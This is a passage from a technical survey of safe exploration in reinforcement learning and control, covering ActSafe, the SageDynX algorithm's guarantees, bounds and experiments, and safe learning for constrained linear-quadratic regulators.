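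Full exploration can be wasteful for an agent with a goal. The goal-directed version computes two target states at which the system can remain at rest. The optimistic target is the best state the agent could reach and return from if the constraint were as favourable as the data allow, less the tolerance $\varepsilon$. The pessimistic target is the best state it can already reach and return from with certainty, up to the accepted failure probability. The agent stops exploring when the pessimistic target is at least as good as the optimistic one. Until then, it next measures at the informative safe point closest to the optimistic target.

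Suppose the rover on the frozen lake is trying to get as close as possible to a depot 20 metres away. At first, the depot is the optimistic target. After taking measurements near 12 metres, the rover can rule out a route across the thin ice, so the optimistic target moves to the near side of that ice, where the rover soon settles. It never surveys the ice behind its starting point.

However long the run lasts, this method's total regret is at most the largest possible loss per unit of time, multiplied by the maximum number of measurements and the maximum duration of one trip. This doesn't contradict the $\sqrt T$ lower bound for linear systems, because here the agent knows the dynamics and the benchmark already allows for the tolerance $\varepsilon$. Once the agent reaches its target, it can stay there without further loss.

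In simulations with a simple wheeled robot, Prajapat and colleagues compared three versions in ten random environments, with four runs in each. All three explored as much as they safely could, and all reached the best safe position in the goal-directed task. Replanning after each measurement was faster than returning every time, and using a known Lipschitz constant was faster still. The experiments used a fixed scaling of the confidence bounds instead of the one in the theorem.

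The method requires known dynamics, because the agent certifies that it can return to the safe set by calculating its trajectory exactly. If the dynamics are uncertain, the agent may miss the safe set even when it knows where every obstacle is.

### Exploring first with unknown dynamics

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that learns unknown dynamics, but in an easier setting. The agent returns to a starting state after each episode, and its constraint is a limit $d$ on expected total cost. It starts with at least one policy known to be safe.

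It enlarges its set of safe policies much as the rover enlarges its stretch of certified ice. Let $P_n(\pi')$ be the highest expected cost of a certified policy $\pi'$ under any model in the confidence set. A new policy $\pi$ joins the set if, for some certified $\pi'$,

$$P_n(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\le d .$$

$D$ limits how much the expected costs of the two policies can differ. It grows with the difference between their actions and shrinks with noise in the dynamics. The agent can therefore certify new policies by reducing its uncertainty about the old ones.

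In the first phase, ActSafe ignores reward. It picks the safe policy whose trajectory could pass through the most uncertain states, runs it for one episode and updates the model. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximising reward within the safe set. The ActSafe paper (As et al.) argues that the first phase is necessary because an agent that pursues only reward has no reason to test a safe but unrewarding policy, even if the test would show that a much better policy is safe.

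With probability at least $1-\delta$, every episode satisfies the cost limit. After enough episodes, the policy is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy that the agent could certify in a given number of expansions if it knew the costs to within $\varepsilon$. The number of episodes needed grows with the sixth power of the episode length and with $1/\varepsilon^2$. For episodes of 100 steps and $\varepsilon=10$, the product of these two factors alone is $10^{10}$.

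In the experiments with Gaussian processes, ActSafe explored for only ten episodes on a pendulum and a pole on a cart. It incurred no safety costs, but its final reward was lower than that of two methods that did incur them, a version of ActSafe that planned with the mean model and an exploration method without safety constraints.

As and colleagues also tested a version with neural networks that learned from camera images. It violated the constraints far less than earlier methods, although one of those methods earned slightly more reward. In tasks with rare rewards, it did substantially better than an agent that pursued only reward. However, each agent first had 200,000 steps to collect data without any penalty for unsafe behaviour, because a neural network with random initial weights can't predict which actions are dangerous. An agent on a single run would need to get such data from a simulator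 or a period under supervision.

Another difference from the tests of Wachi and Sui and of Prajapat and colleagues is that ActSafe's first phase has a fixed length. ActSafe doesn't check whether a larger safe set could still improve the reward, so it may keep exploring after it has certified the best policy for its task.

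## A complete rule for safe control of unknown dynamics

SageDynX, the algorithm behind the drone example at the start, needs neither the known dynamics that SageMPC requires nor the resets that ActSafe relies on. Prajapat and colleagues designed it to learn unknown dynamics along a single trajectory, keep every state within its limits with high probability, and stop exploring when further learning could add little reward. *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*, a NeurIPS paper by Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, presented an earlier version.

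### Two sets of policies

The agent starts in a safe set $\mathcal X_n^{\text{safe}}$, where a known controller can keep the system for ever under every model in the confidence set $\mathcal F_n$. It plans trips that leave this set and return to it within $H$ steps, and sorts the possible policies into two overlapping sets. A policy $\pi$ belongs to the pessimistic policy set $\Pi_n^{p}$ if

$$x_h\in\mathcal X,\quad u_h\in\mathcal U,\quad x_H\in\mathcal X_n^{\text{safe}}\qquad\text{for every } f\in\mathcal F_n .$$

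A policy belongs to the optimistic policy set $\Pi_n^{o,\varepsilon}$ if it meets the same conditions for at least one $f\in\mathcal F_n$ and stays a margin $\varepsilon$ away from every limit. For both policy sets, the conditions must hold for every disturbance up to a known size $\bar\eta$.

If the confidence set contains the true dynamics, every pessimistic policy is safe in reality. Every policy that is safe in reality with margin $\varepsilon$ is also in the optimistic set. The agent carries out only pessimistic policies and uses the optimistic set to judge what it might be missing.

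Suppose a cart on a rail starts at 0 and must not go beyond 1. An action $u$ moves it by $bu$, where the true $b$ is 1. The cart makes one move out, earns a reward equal to its position, and makes the opposite move back, which returns it to 0 whatever $b$ is. Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.05.

| Possible $b$ | Certainly safe: $u$ up to | Possibly safe with margin: $u$ up to | Best guaranteed reward | Best possible reward with margin |
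|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.833 | 1.188 | 0.667 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.952 | 1.000 | 0.905 | 0.95 |
| 0.98 to 1.02 | 0.980 | 0.969 | 0.961 | 0.95 |

In the last row, every move that might be safe with the margin is certainly safe, so the agent has nothing left to explore. This requires an error in $b$ of at most 0.026. Without the margin, the agent would have to know $b$ exactly, which is impossible with a finite amount of noisy data. An agent that accepts a reward 0.05 below the best possible one can stop earlier, when the error is 0.053.

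The pessimistic set grows as the agent learns, but it can't skip over unsafe policies to reach safe ones beyond them. Prajapat and colleagues therefore compare the agent only with policies that connect to the pessimistic set through a continuous series of safe policies. Suppose a drone's safe set lies on one side of a wide pillar. The drone can shorten an out-and-back trip little by little until it never leaves home. It can't shrink a loop around the pillar this way, because the loop would eventually hit the pillar. The benchmark therefore excludes the loop, unless the drone could certify such a loop as safe from the start.

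### Why a missed target still yields information

SageMPC picks an uncertain point and drives there. An agent with unknown dynamics may miss the point and pass only through states it already knows well. Proposition 2 of Prajapat and colleagues rules this out if the agent aims for a state that is uncertain enough.

The rule uses two thresholds for the confidence width: a planning threshold $\varepsilon_d$ and a smaller measurement threshold $\varepsilon_c$. The agent looks for a pessimistic policy that would reach a width of at least $\varepsilon_d$ under some model in the confidence set. The proposition guarantees that at least one measurement on the real path has a width of at least $\varepsilon_c$.

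The proof assumes the opposite, that every width on the real path is below $\varepsilon_c$. Let $e_h$ be the distance between the planned and the real path after $h$ steps. As before, $L$ is the factor by which one step can magnify a distance, and $L_w$ limits how fast the width changes from one state to the next. The width at the planned state is then below $\varepsilon_c+L_we_h$, so

$$e_{h+1}<(L+L_w)\,e_h+\varepsilon_c+\bar\eta .$$

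Write $S_h(a)=1+a+\dots+a^{h-1}$. Starting from $e_0=0$, the distance stays below $S_h(L+L_w)(\varepsilon_c+\bar\eta)$. When the plan reaches its uncertain target, the width at the real state can be lower than at the target by at most $L_w$ times this distance. The agent makes up for the difference by setting

$$\varepsilon_d=\varepsilon_c+L_w\,S_{H_c}(L+L_w)\,(\varepsilon_c+\bar\eta),$$

where $H_c$ is the length of the plan. The width at the real state is then at least $\varepsilon_c$ after all, which contradicts the assumption.

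For a drone with $L=0.8$, $L_w=0.1$, a ten-step plan, no disturbance and a measurement threshold of 1 centimetre, the planning threshold is 1.65 centimetres. If the drone comes within 6.5 centimetres of its target, the model's width at the drone's position is still at least 1 centimetre. If it misses by more, the model's width must have been at least 1 centimetre somewhere along the way, and the drone has taken a measurement there.

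The target only needs to be uncertain under one model, so great uncertainty does not prevent the agent from finding a target. An earlier controller by Soloperto and colleagues seeks information under the worst-case model. According to Prajapat and colleagues, the more uncertain the system is, the less informative the data that controller can guarantee, and its guarantees hold only in the limit of infinite time.

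### The three tolerances

The third tolerance is the benchmark's margin $\varepsilon$, which must be large enough for the following argument to hold. Suppose no pessimistic policy can reach a width of $\varepsilon_d$ any more, and consider a policy just outside the pessimistic set that is safe with a margin of $\varepsilon/2$ under at least one model. If the paths under all the models stay within $\varepsilon/2$ of one another, the policy is safe under every model and so belongs in the pessimistic set. No such policy can therefore lie just outside the set, so the set already contains every policy with this margin that connects to it. The other half of the margin allows for disturbances that push the agent off course as it moves to its starting point.

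With $L_\pi$ for the Lipschitz constant of the policy, the margin must satisfy

$$\varepsilon>4\max\{1,L_\pi\}\sum_{j=0}^{H_c-1}(L+L_w)^j\big(\varepsilon_d+L_w\,S_{H_c-j-1}(L)\,\bar\eta\big).$$

Without disturbances, and with $L_\pi$ at most 1, this becomes

$$\varepsilon>4\,S\,(1+L_wS)\,\varepsilon_c,\qquad S=S_{H_c}(L+L_w).$$

The table gives the smallest margin for $L_w=0.1$. The last column is the square of $\varepsilon/\varepsilon_c$, relative to the first row.

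| $L$ | Plan length | $\varepsilon_d/\varepsilon_c$ | $\varepsilon/\varepsilon_c$ | Relative square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 1.65 | 43 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 1.88 | 66 | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 31 | 1.96 | 75 | 3.1 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 3.60 | 373 | 75 |
| 1.1 | 20 | 19.7 | 14,700 | 117,000 |
| 1.1 | 31 | 143 | 811,000 | 356 million |

Suppose we want a drone to be able to fly within half a metre of its limits. The measurement threshold can be 1.2 centimetres with $L=0.8$ and ten steps, but it has to be 0.034 millimetres with $L=1.1$ and 20 steps.

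The square matters because it enters the bound on exploration. Theorem 1 states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent stays within its limits at all times, runs out of informative plans after at most $n^\star$ rounds, and can then certify every policy in the connected benchmark, after a short move inside the safe set if necessary. The bound $n^\star$ is the largest integer that satisfies

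$$\frac{n^\star}{\beta_{n^\star}\gamma_{n^\star}}\le\frac{C_1}{\varepsilon_c^2},\qquad C_1=\frac{8H_c}{\ln(1+H_c/\sigma^2)},$$

where $\beta_n$ and $\gamma_n$ are the confidence factor and the maximum information gain from before. Each round takes at most $H_c$ steps, so exploration takes at most $n^\star H_c$ steps in total. For a fixed margin, going from ten to 20 steps raises the right-hand side through $\varepsilon_c$ by a factor of 2.4 if $L=0.8$, and by about 1,500 if $L=1.1$. $C_1$ grows as well, by a factor of 1.8 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and $\beta_n\gamma_n$ adds to the total because it increases with $n$.

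Even for a simple problem, $n^\star$ is far larger than the number of rounds the agent needs. Suppose the drone's drag is the same at every speed, so the agent has only one number to learn, with $B=2$, $\delta=0.05$, noise of 0.1 and rounds of ten steps. For a threshold of 0.01, the formula gives about 84 million rounds, but the width falls below 0.01 after about 17,000 measurements, or 1,700 rounds. The theorem therefore proves that exploration ends, but its bound is too loose to use for scheduling test flights.

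Disturbances also impose a minimum margin that the agent cannot reduce by collecting more data. Even if the measurement threshold goes to zero, the formula requires a margin of about 25 times $\bar\eta$ for $L=0.8$ and ten steps, and about 14,500 times $\bar\eta$ for $L=1.1$ and 20 steps. For a disturbance of up to 1 millimetre per step, the margin is about 2.5 centimetres in the first case and more than 14 metres in the second.

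Prajapat and colleagues attribute the difference between the exponential growth for $L>1$ and the polynomial bound of Kakade and colleagues to assumptions. In the linear case, Kakade and colleagues need a policy that stabilises the system, which corresponds to $L<1$ in a suitably weighted measure of distance. With $L<1$, the analysis of SageDynX also gives a polynomial bound. A controller that corrects deviations quickly therefore makes a large difference to what the agent can certify. As in the earlier error bound, however, $L<1$ is not enough if $L+L_w$ exceeds 1.

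### The algorithm

An agent could explore until no informative plan is left and only then maximise its reward. SageDynX avoids most of this work by checking the reward as it goes. In each round, it takes these steps:

1. It solves the optimistic problem, which looks for the highest reward over all starting states in the safe set, all models in the confidence set and all optimistic policies. Call the result $J^o$.
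2. It solves the pessimistic problem, which looks for the pessimistic policy with the highest guaranteed reward. Call that reward $J^p$.
3. If $J^p$ is close enough to $J^o$, it returns to the safe set, steers to the best starting state, carries out the pessimistic policy and stops exploring.
4. Otherwise, it looks for a pessimistic policy from its current state that reaches a width of at least $\varepsilon_d$ under some model.
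5. It follows this policy until it has a measurement with a width of at least $\varepsilon_c$, updates the model and starts the next round from wherever it is.

If step 4 finds no informative plan, the agent first returns to the safe set, as SageMPC does. Prajapat and colleagues include this case for the proof and report that it typically does not occur in practice.

As with SageMPC, the agent can always return safely by following the rest of its old plan. This remains true with unknown dynamics because new data can only remove models from the confidence set.

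Step 4 leaves the choice among informative plans open. Prajapat and colleagues suggest staying close to the path that the optimistic problem found, because an accurate model along that path is enough for a near-optimal policy. Suppose a drone has a certified route with a guaranteed reward of 9, and flying through a gap between two trees might earn 10. Under some models in the confidence set, the drone clears the gap, and under others it hits a branch. The drone can't try the gap yet, but it can fly slowly nearby and practise the turn in open air. It then learns either that the gap is safe or that it can't pass through with the required margin. Either way, it can choose between the two routes without learning how it behaves far from the gap.

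### The stopping test

Steps 1 to 3 apply the earlier rule of comparing an optimistic value with a pessimistic one, but now safety is uncertain as well as reward. The best policy in the benchmark is in the optimistic set, so its true reward is at most $J^o$. The policy from step 2 has a true reward of at least $J^p$ once the agent is at the right starting state.

To compute $J^p$, the agent predicts the reward with its mean model and subtracts the most that model error could take away. With $w_i$ for the width at step $i$ and $L_r$ for the reward's sensitivity to the state, as before, the penalty is

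$$L_r\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\sum_{i=0}^{h-1}L^{\,h-1-i}\,w_i .$$

The paper instead weights $w_i$ by $L^i$, which does not follow from its own recursion and can make the penalty too small. Suppose $L=0.8$ and the model is uncertain only at the ninth step of a ten-step plan, with width $w$. The true state can then differ from the mean prediction by $0.5w$, so the last reward can be off by $0.5\,L_r w$, but the paper's formula subtracts only $0.34\,L_r w$. An implementation should use the weights above.

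With the right weights, the penalty is usually larger than necessary. In the cart example, the exact guaranteed reward comes within 0.05 of the best possible reward once the error in $b$ falls to 0.053. With the penalty, the error has to fall to 0.034, because the formula subtracts the whole width even though the mean model is at most half a width from the truth.

The agent stops when

$$J^p\ge J^o-3L_r\,\varepsilon_d\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}S_h(L).$$

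Theorem 2 states that SageDynX is safe throughout with probability at least $1-\delta$, always has a feasible plan, stops after at most $n^\star$ rounds, and ends with a near-optimal policy. That policy's reward is at least that of the best policy in the connected benchmark, minus the tolerance in the stopping test and a term for errors on the way to the starting state. The theorem requires the margin $\varepsilon$ to be up to 50% larger than in the table.

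The part about stopping has a gap. To prove that the test eventually succeeds, Prajapat and colleagues bound the difference between $J^o$ and $J^p$ at the point where no informative plan is left. With the corrected weights, their bound simplifies to at most

$$3L_r(\varepsilon_d+\bar\eta)\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}S_h(L+L_w).$$

For plans of more than two steps, this is larger than the tolerance in the test unless $L_w$ and $\bar\eta$ are both zero, in which case the two are equal. With $L_w=0.1$ and no disturbance, it is 1.26 times the tolerance for $L=0.8$ and ten steps, and 2.2 times for $L=1.1$ and 20 steps. With the paper's own weights, the ratios are 1.22 and 2.8, so the mismatch does not come from the weights.

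The agent could therefore run out of informative plans while the test still fails, and so could neither explore further nor stop. It would remain safe, because safety depends only on carrying out pessimistic policies, and the guarantee for an agent whose test succeeds is unchanged. The simplest repair is to use the larger expression as the tolerance. The agent then stops within $n^\star$ rounds, but its guaranteed reward falls by as much as the tolerance rises. For $L=0.8$, $L_w=0.1$, $L_r=1$, ten steps and no disturbance, the repaired tolerance is about 173 times the measurement threshold $\varepsilon_c$, so an agent that accepts a loss of 1 over the whole plan has to set $\varepsilon_c$ at about 0.006.

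Like the earlier rule, the test can succeed while the model is still poor over much of the state space. The agent doesn't have to run the test in every round, since the optimistic and pessimistic problems need not affect where it explores. It can instead check whether all widths along the optimistic path are below $\varepsilon_d$, which takes less computation because it avoids the pessimistic problem, but may require more rounds.

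All versions require the true maximum of the optimistic problem, which Prajapat and colleagues assume the agent can find. Their implementation uses sequential quadratic programming, which improves a plan step by step and can stop at a local maximum. If the agent misses the best optimistic plan, $J^o$ is too low and the agent may stop exploring too early.

### A lower bound on the data

The bound $n^\star$ limits how long SageDynX can take, but a better algorithm might need far fewer measurements. Theorem 3 of Prajapat and colleagues gives a minimum for any algorithm with the same near-optimality guarantee. For a system with $n_x$ state components and a sufficiently small target $\varepsilon$, this minimum is of order

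$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac B\varepsilon\Big)^{n_x/2}\quad\text{or}\quad\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\frac B\varepsilon\Big)^{n_x/\nu}$$

for the squared exponential kernel and the Matérn kernel respectively, where $\nu$ is the smoothness of the Matérn kernel.

The proof uses a simple system in which the next state depends only on the action and the reward is the state itself. The run is so short that the agent only has to find the action with the best average result. Any algorithm that could learn the dynamics quickly could also find this action quickly, and Scarlett and colleagues proved in 2017 that no algorithm can. Scarlett and colleagues assumed Gaussian noise, so Prajapat and colleagues extend the result to bounded noise by cutting off rare large values.

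For the squared exponential kernel, SageDynX needs at most on the order of

$$\frac1{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac1\varepsilon\Big)^{2n_x}$$

measurements. Prajapat and colleagues call this close to optimal because only the power of the logarithm differs. The difference can still be large in practice. For $B=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and four state components, the logarithmic factor is about 21 in the lower bound and about 200,000 in the upper one. For the Matérn kernel, the gap is larger.

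Two further details limit the comparison. First, the theorem has the number of state components in the exponent, but the exponent in the original search problem is the number of inputs of the unknown function. In the system used for the proof, those inputs are the action components. Second, SageDynX's guarantee holds only for $\varepsilon$ above a multiple of the disturbance bound, so the two bounds can't be compared as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero at a fixed noise level.

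The lower bound also leaves out any extra measurements that safety might require. In the system used for the proof, the safe set is the entire state space and no limit is ever active, so an agent that ignored safety would need just as many measurements. By contrast, the upper bound in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), for finite decision processes with a limit on expected cost, grows as the region of permitted policies gets smaller.

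### Experiments

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on three simulated systems. The pendulum starts at the bottom and has to get as close as possible to a target without touching a wall or swinging too fast. The drone follows a heart-shaped path under aerodynamic disturbance, and the car follows a line around an elliptical track. The planning horizon is 31 steps for all three.

| | Pendulum | Drone | Car |
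|---|---|---|---|
| State components | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Measurements before the run | 27 | 256 | 64 |
| Sampled models | 50 | 15 | 15 |
| Time step | 0.015 s | 0.1 s | 0.06 s |
| Time covered by a plan | 0.47 s | 3.1 s | 1.9 s |
| Agent replans | every 5 steps | every 2 steps | every step |

One baseline never learns and relies on measurements taken before the run. A two-stage baseline, similar to ActSafe but without resets, explores first and then pursues reward. The benchmark is a clairvoyant controller that is given the true dynamics. Regret is the distance between the agent's position and this controller's, summed over time. Each result is an average over ten random seeds.

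With the drone and the car, SageDynX's regret was about a tenth of either baseline's. SageDynX strayed from the ideal path at first, while it collected data, and then converged towards it. The drone that didn't learn soon failed to follow the heart. With the pendulum, Prajapat and colleagues compared SageDynX only with the baseline that didn't learn, which avoided fast swings for safety and stayed far from the ideal motion.

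The comparison with the two-stage baseline depends heavily on the length of the baseline's first stage, which was 500 steps for the drone and 1,000 for the car. Both reference paths are 500 steps long, so the drone ignored its task for one complete heart and the car for two laps, and regret began to fall only afterwards. The experiments therefore show that SageDynX is much better than long exploration that ignores the task. A first stage of 50 steps would have been a harder test, and it may have been long enough to learn the models, which have nine unknown coefficients for the car and 21 for the drone.

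Computing one sequence of actions for the car took 32 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 7.7 milliseconds, on a laptop processor with a graphics card. This is within the car's 60-millisecond time step. The agent saves time by checking each plan only against the sampled models.

For such a check to guarantee safety, the agent must tighten its limits by an amount that depends on the number of samples. Prajapat and colleagues left out this tightening and instead adjusted the number of samples until the samples covered the possible paths well. They also planned a fixed sequence of actions, although the theory allows policies that react to the state. Without the tightening, the evidence that these experiments were safe comes from simulation experience rather than Theorem 2. They observed no violations with the drone or the car, but ten safe runs rule out only violation rates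 above 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

The measurements taken before the run also made the task easier. For the pendulum and the drone, they formed a grid across the permitted range of states and actions, including its edges. A real drone would need to get this data from a simulator or earlier flights, because it could not yet fly safely to the edges of its range. The car's data came only from around its starting state, which is closer to what an agent has when it must learn as it goes.

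The reference point in the drone and car tasks moves from step to step, while the theory assumes a reward that depends only on the state and action. The results consist of regret curves and computing times, so they do not show how soon the stopping test would have ended exploration.

### What the guarantee assumes

The strongest requirement is that, from every state in the safe set, a known controller must keep the system at least $\varepsilon$ inside the set's edge at the next step, for every model and disturbance. A drone can often meet this requirement by hovering. In the experiment, the drone's safe set was a small region around any state with zero velocity, so it always had to be able to slow down almost to a standstill within 3.1 seconds.

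Theorem 2 also assumes that the agent knows the dynamics inside the safe set to within $\varepsilon_c$ for every permitted action, the same accuracy it uses as its threshold for informative measurements elsewhere. In the earlier example with half a metre of margin, $\varepsilon_c$ was 1.2 centimetres or 0.034 millimetres, depending on $L$ and the length of the plan. The agent may not be able to reach this accuracy by itself, because some permitted actions would take it out of the safe set with no guaranteed way back. But the proofs use the assumption only where the agent steers from one safe state to another, so accuracy for those manoeuvres would be enough.

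Another condition is controllability, which means that under every model in the confidence set, the agent can move between any two states in the safe set within a fixed time without leaving the set. This lets it reach the best starting state after it stops exploring. A car on a one-way street could fail this condition if it has to leave the safe set to get back.

The safety guarantee also requires that no disturbance, such as a gust, ever exceed a hard limit $\bar\eta$. Setting the limit higher makes the agent more cautious and, through the formula for $\varepsilon$, enlarges the margin in proportion. Prajapat and colleagues name this requirement as one of two main limitations and suggest replacing it with a probabilistic prediction of disturbances, which would weaken the safety guarantee.

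Their other main limitation is the horizon. Safety holds for all time, but near-optimality covers only the reward over $H$ steps of a trip that ends in the safe set. If the best way round a bend needs a speed from which the car can't return to its safe set in time, the benchmark excludes it. A longer horizon would include it, but for $L=1.1$, going from 10 to 20 steps makes the bound on exploration more than a thousand times larger. The final policy may also take up to $\Delta H$ additional steps to reach its starting state, and the reward it earns in those steps counts in its favour. A separate result compares the two policies over the same number of steps, with the agent already at that state.

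Prajapat and colleagues point to turnpike theory for rewards without a time limit. The theory applies to systems whose best long plan spends most of its time near one favourable way of operating, wherever the plan starts and ends. The agent could then learn nearly all it needs to know about a long plan from a short one, though nobody has yet proved this for SageDynX.

### Work since SageDynX

Several papers from 2026 develop parts of this approach. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) aims to reduce the computation the model needs, and tests the model in a safe predictive controller that steers the system to the most uncertain states it can visit. The safety guarantee holds whether the system resets after each exploration step or continues from the state it has reached. The controller's objective contains no reward, so the method corresponds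 to the full exploration of Theorem 1 and, unlike SageDynX, doesn't focus exploration on the task.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a cautious but suboptimal policy, which may come from recorded data or a simulator. Its algorithm, SOOPER, explores optimistically and falls back on the cautious policy when safety is uncertain. Wendl, As and colleagues prove that SOOPER stays safe while learning and converges to an optimal policy. The cautious policy has much the same role as the controller in SageDynX's safe set, but an engineer may find it easier to supply a complete working policy than a region with a proof. Vignola and colleagues place SOOPER among methods for limits on expected cost, so it does not replace the state-wise guarantee.

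Like SageDynX, the algorithm of Vignola and colleagues treats exploration as a constraint. The agent takes the most rewarding path that is informative enough, so there is no exploration bonus to tune. Because Vignola and colleagues assume Gaussian noise, they can also use the argument of Kakade and colleagues to avoid exponential growth with the horizon.

That argument doesn't carry over easily to SageDynX, which bounds the expected cost. A state-wise limit applies to every path, and under unbounded Gaussian noise no plan could satisfy it for every possible disturbance.

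## Whether safety makes learning more expensive

The lower bound of Prajapat and colleagues doesn't settle whether safety itself makes learning harder, but there are simple reasons to think it does. A safe agent must skip some of the most informative experiments. It must also keep a margin from its safety limits, and that margin shrinks only as its model improves. If the best policy runs along a limit, the agent loses reward in proportion to the margin.

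### The price of a margin

Suppose the reward is the agent's position, which must not exceed 1. The position is the action plus an offset that the agent knows only to within $w$. Because the offset could be $w$ higher than the estimate, the agent has to aim for $1-w$. With $w=0.01$, it aims 0.01 short of the best position. If there were no limit and the reward fell with the squared distance from 1, the agent could aim for 1 and lose at most 0.0001.

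In the earlier stopping-time calculation, the same change from a quadratic to a linear loss raised the total over 10,000 steps from 200 to 877, and made the total grow as $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt T$.

Next to a limit, small experiments also cause more loss per unit of information than large ones. Away from any limit, random changes of size $s$ in the action cause a loss of about $s^2$ per step. Next to a limit, the agent first has to step back by $s$ to make room for them, so the loss is about $s$. Reducing $s$ from 1 to 0.1 then cuts the loss by a factor of 10 but the information by a factor of 100. Suppose that no experiment can be larger than 1 and that the agent learns only from experiments. Noise that fades as $t^{-1/4}$ then leads to a total loss of about 2,200 over 10,000 steps, compared with 877 for one burst of large experiments at the start. Fading noise works well for linear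 systems without limits, but an agent that works at a limit does better with a few large experiments well inside it.

### When acting safely supplies the data

The figure of 877 assumes that the agent learns nothing while it exploits. In the example with the offset, this is wrong, because the agent can subtract its action from its measured position at every step and so estimate the offset whatever it does. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, $w$ is about $1/\sqrt t$ after $t$ steps, and the total loss is

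$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{\sqrt t}\approx 2\sqrt T,$$

or about 200 for 10,000 steps. An agent that keeps a margin of three standard errors loses about 600, but its loss still grows as $\sqrt T$. This is free exploration, information that arrives as a by-product of acting for reward or safety.

The limit still increases the loss in this example. With a quadratic loss and data that took no extra loss to collect, the total would be the sum of $1/t$, which is only about 10. But even in linear systems without limits, the agent has to accept extra loss to collect data, so regret grows as $\sqrt T$. A limit can therefore raise the loss from each model error without changing the $\sqrt T$ rate, as long as acting within the limit yields enough data.

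### Linear control with limits

The first guarantees for linear systems with quadratic cost and limits on state and action follow the margin argument. Dean, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, require those limits to hold under every disturbance up to a known size. The agent starts with rough estimates of $A$ and $B$ and bounds on their errors. It then adds bounded noise to the actions of a controller that is safe for every model within those bounds.

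To find such a controller, Dean and colleagues write the state as a weighted sum of past disturbances and treat model error as if it enlarged the disturbances. In the scalar example with $a=b=1$ and a gain of 0.618, each step multiplies the state by 0.382. If disturbances never exceed 0.1, the state stays within $0.1/(1-0.382)=0.162$. If the agent knows $a$ only to within 0.124, the factor could be as high as 0.506 and the state could reach 0.202. Adding exploratory noise of up to 0.05 to each action would help reduce this uncertainty but raise the bound to 0.304, so the agent needs a safety margin for exploration as well as for model error.

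Dean and colleagues bound the excess cost of the controller that the agent designs after it finishes learning. Li, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees*, let the agent improve its controller during a single run. Limits make this harder. Switching between two controllers can violate a limit even if each is safe alone, because the new controller may take over in a state that it would never have reached itself.

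Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, attribute regret of order $T^{2/3}$ to both approaches. The benchmark in both is the best linear controller that is safe under every possible disturbance, and this benchmark can be weak. If the noise is Gaussian, the state can be arbitrarily large, so the only linear controller that always keeps the expected next position within fixed limits is the one that makes it zero at every step. In the scalar example, this controller has an average cost of 2, compared with 1.618 for the unconstrained optimum, even if the limits are so wide that the system almost never comes near them.

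Schiffer and Janson therefore use a stronger benchmark that includes nonlinear controllers. One example is a truncated linear controller, which applies $u=-kx$ as long as the expected next position stays within the limits and otherwise picks the action that puts this position exactly on the limit. When the limits are wide, this controller performs almost as well as the unconstrained optimum.

Their system has one number for the state, and the constraint applies to the expected next position:

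$$D_L\le a x_t+b u_t\le D_U .$$

The constraint limits the position the agent aims for, which is equivalent to limiting its actual position if the noise is bounded. If the noise is unbounded, the guarantee covers only the position it aims for. The agent knows the noise distribution, the length of the run $T$, a range for each of $a$ and $b$, and an initial controller that stays slightly inside the limits. The probability that it ever breaks the constraint falls faster than $1/T$.

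Their more general algorithm explores for about $T^{2/3}$ steps. It then repeatedly fits a model, computes the best controller for it, and corrects any action that would be unsafe under some model still possible. Without constants and logarithms, the regret for a run of a million steps has these parts:

| Source of regret | Error stays at 0.01 after exploration | Error falls as $1/\sqrt t$ |
|---|---|---|
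| Initial exploration | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Controller designed for the wrong model | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Corrections for safety | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance variation in cost | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The middle column gives the $T^{2/3}$ rate. The last column gives $\sqrt T$, but the agent has to keep learning after its exploration phase without adding noise.

### How a limit reveals the dynamics

Schiffer and Janson prove that the limits can make this possible. As shown earlier, under the linear controller $u=-0.618\,x$, data from the system with $a=b=1$ look the same as data from one with $a=1.309$ and $b=1.5$. If the expected next position must stay between −0.5 and 0.5, the linear action respects the limits for states up to 1.309 in either direction. At $x=2$, the linear action would be −1.236 and leave the expected next position at 0.764, so the controller must apply −1.5 instead. The expected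 next position is then 0.5 in the first system and 0.368 in the second. Because of this difference, repeated corrections let the agent tell the two systems apart.

With Gaussian noise of variance 1, the truncated controller in this example makes a correction in about one in five steps. Together, these corrections provide roughly as much information about the missing direction as adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to every action.

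The exploration itself adds no regret because regret is only the cost above that of the benchmark controller, which knows the dynamics and still has to make the same corrections. The agent incurs some regret by correcting slightly too early or too strongly, but this loss is proportional to its model error and shrinks as the corrections supply data.

The proof requires noise that is large relative to the limits. A single disturbance must have a constant probability of moving the state from the lower limit to the point where corrections begin at the upper limit. In the example, this takes a disturbance of at least 1.81, which Gaussian noise of variance 1 produces about 3.5 per cent of the time. Gaussian noise satisfies the condition for any fixed limits, but the probability can be tiny. With limits at −3 and 3 and the same gain, the probability is about $10^{-27}$, so the corrections would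 supply no useful data in any real run. The $\sqrt T$ bound still holds, but only for sufficiently long runs.

### Tight and loose limits

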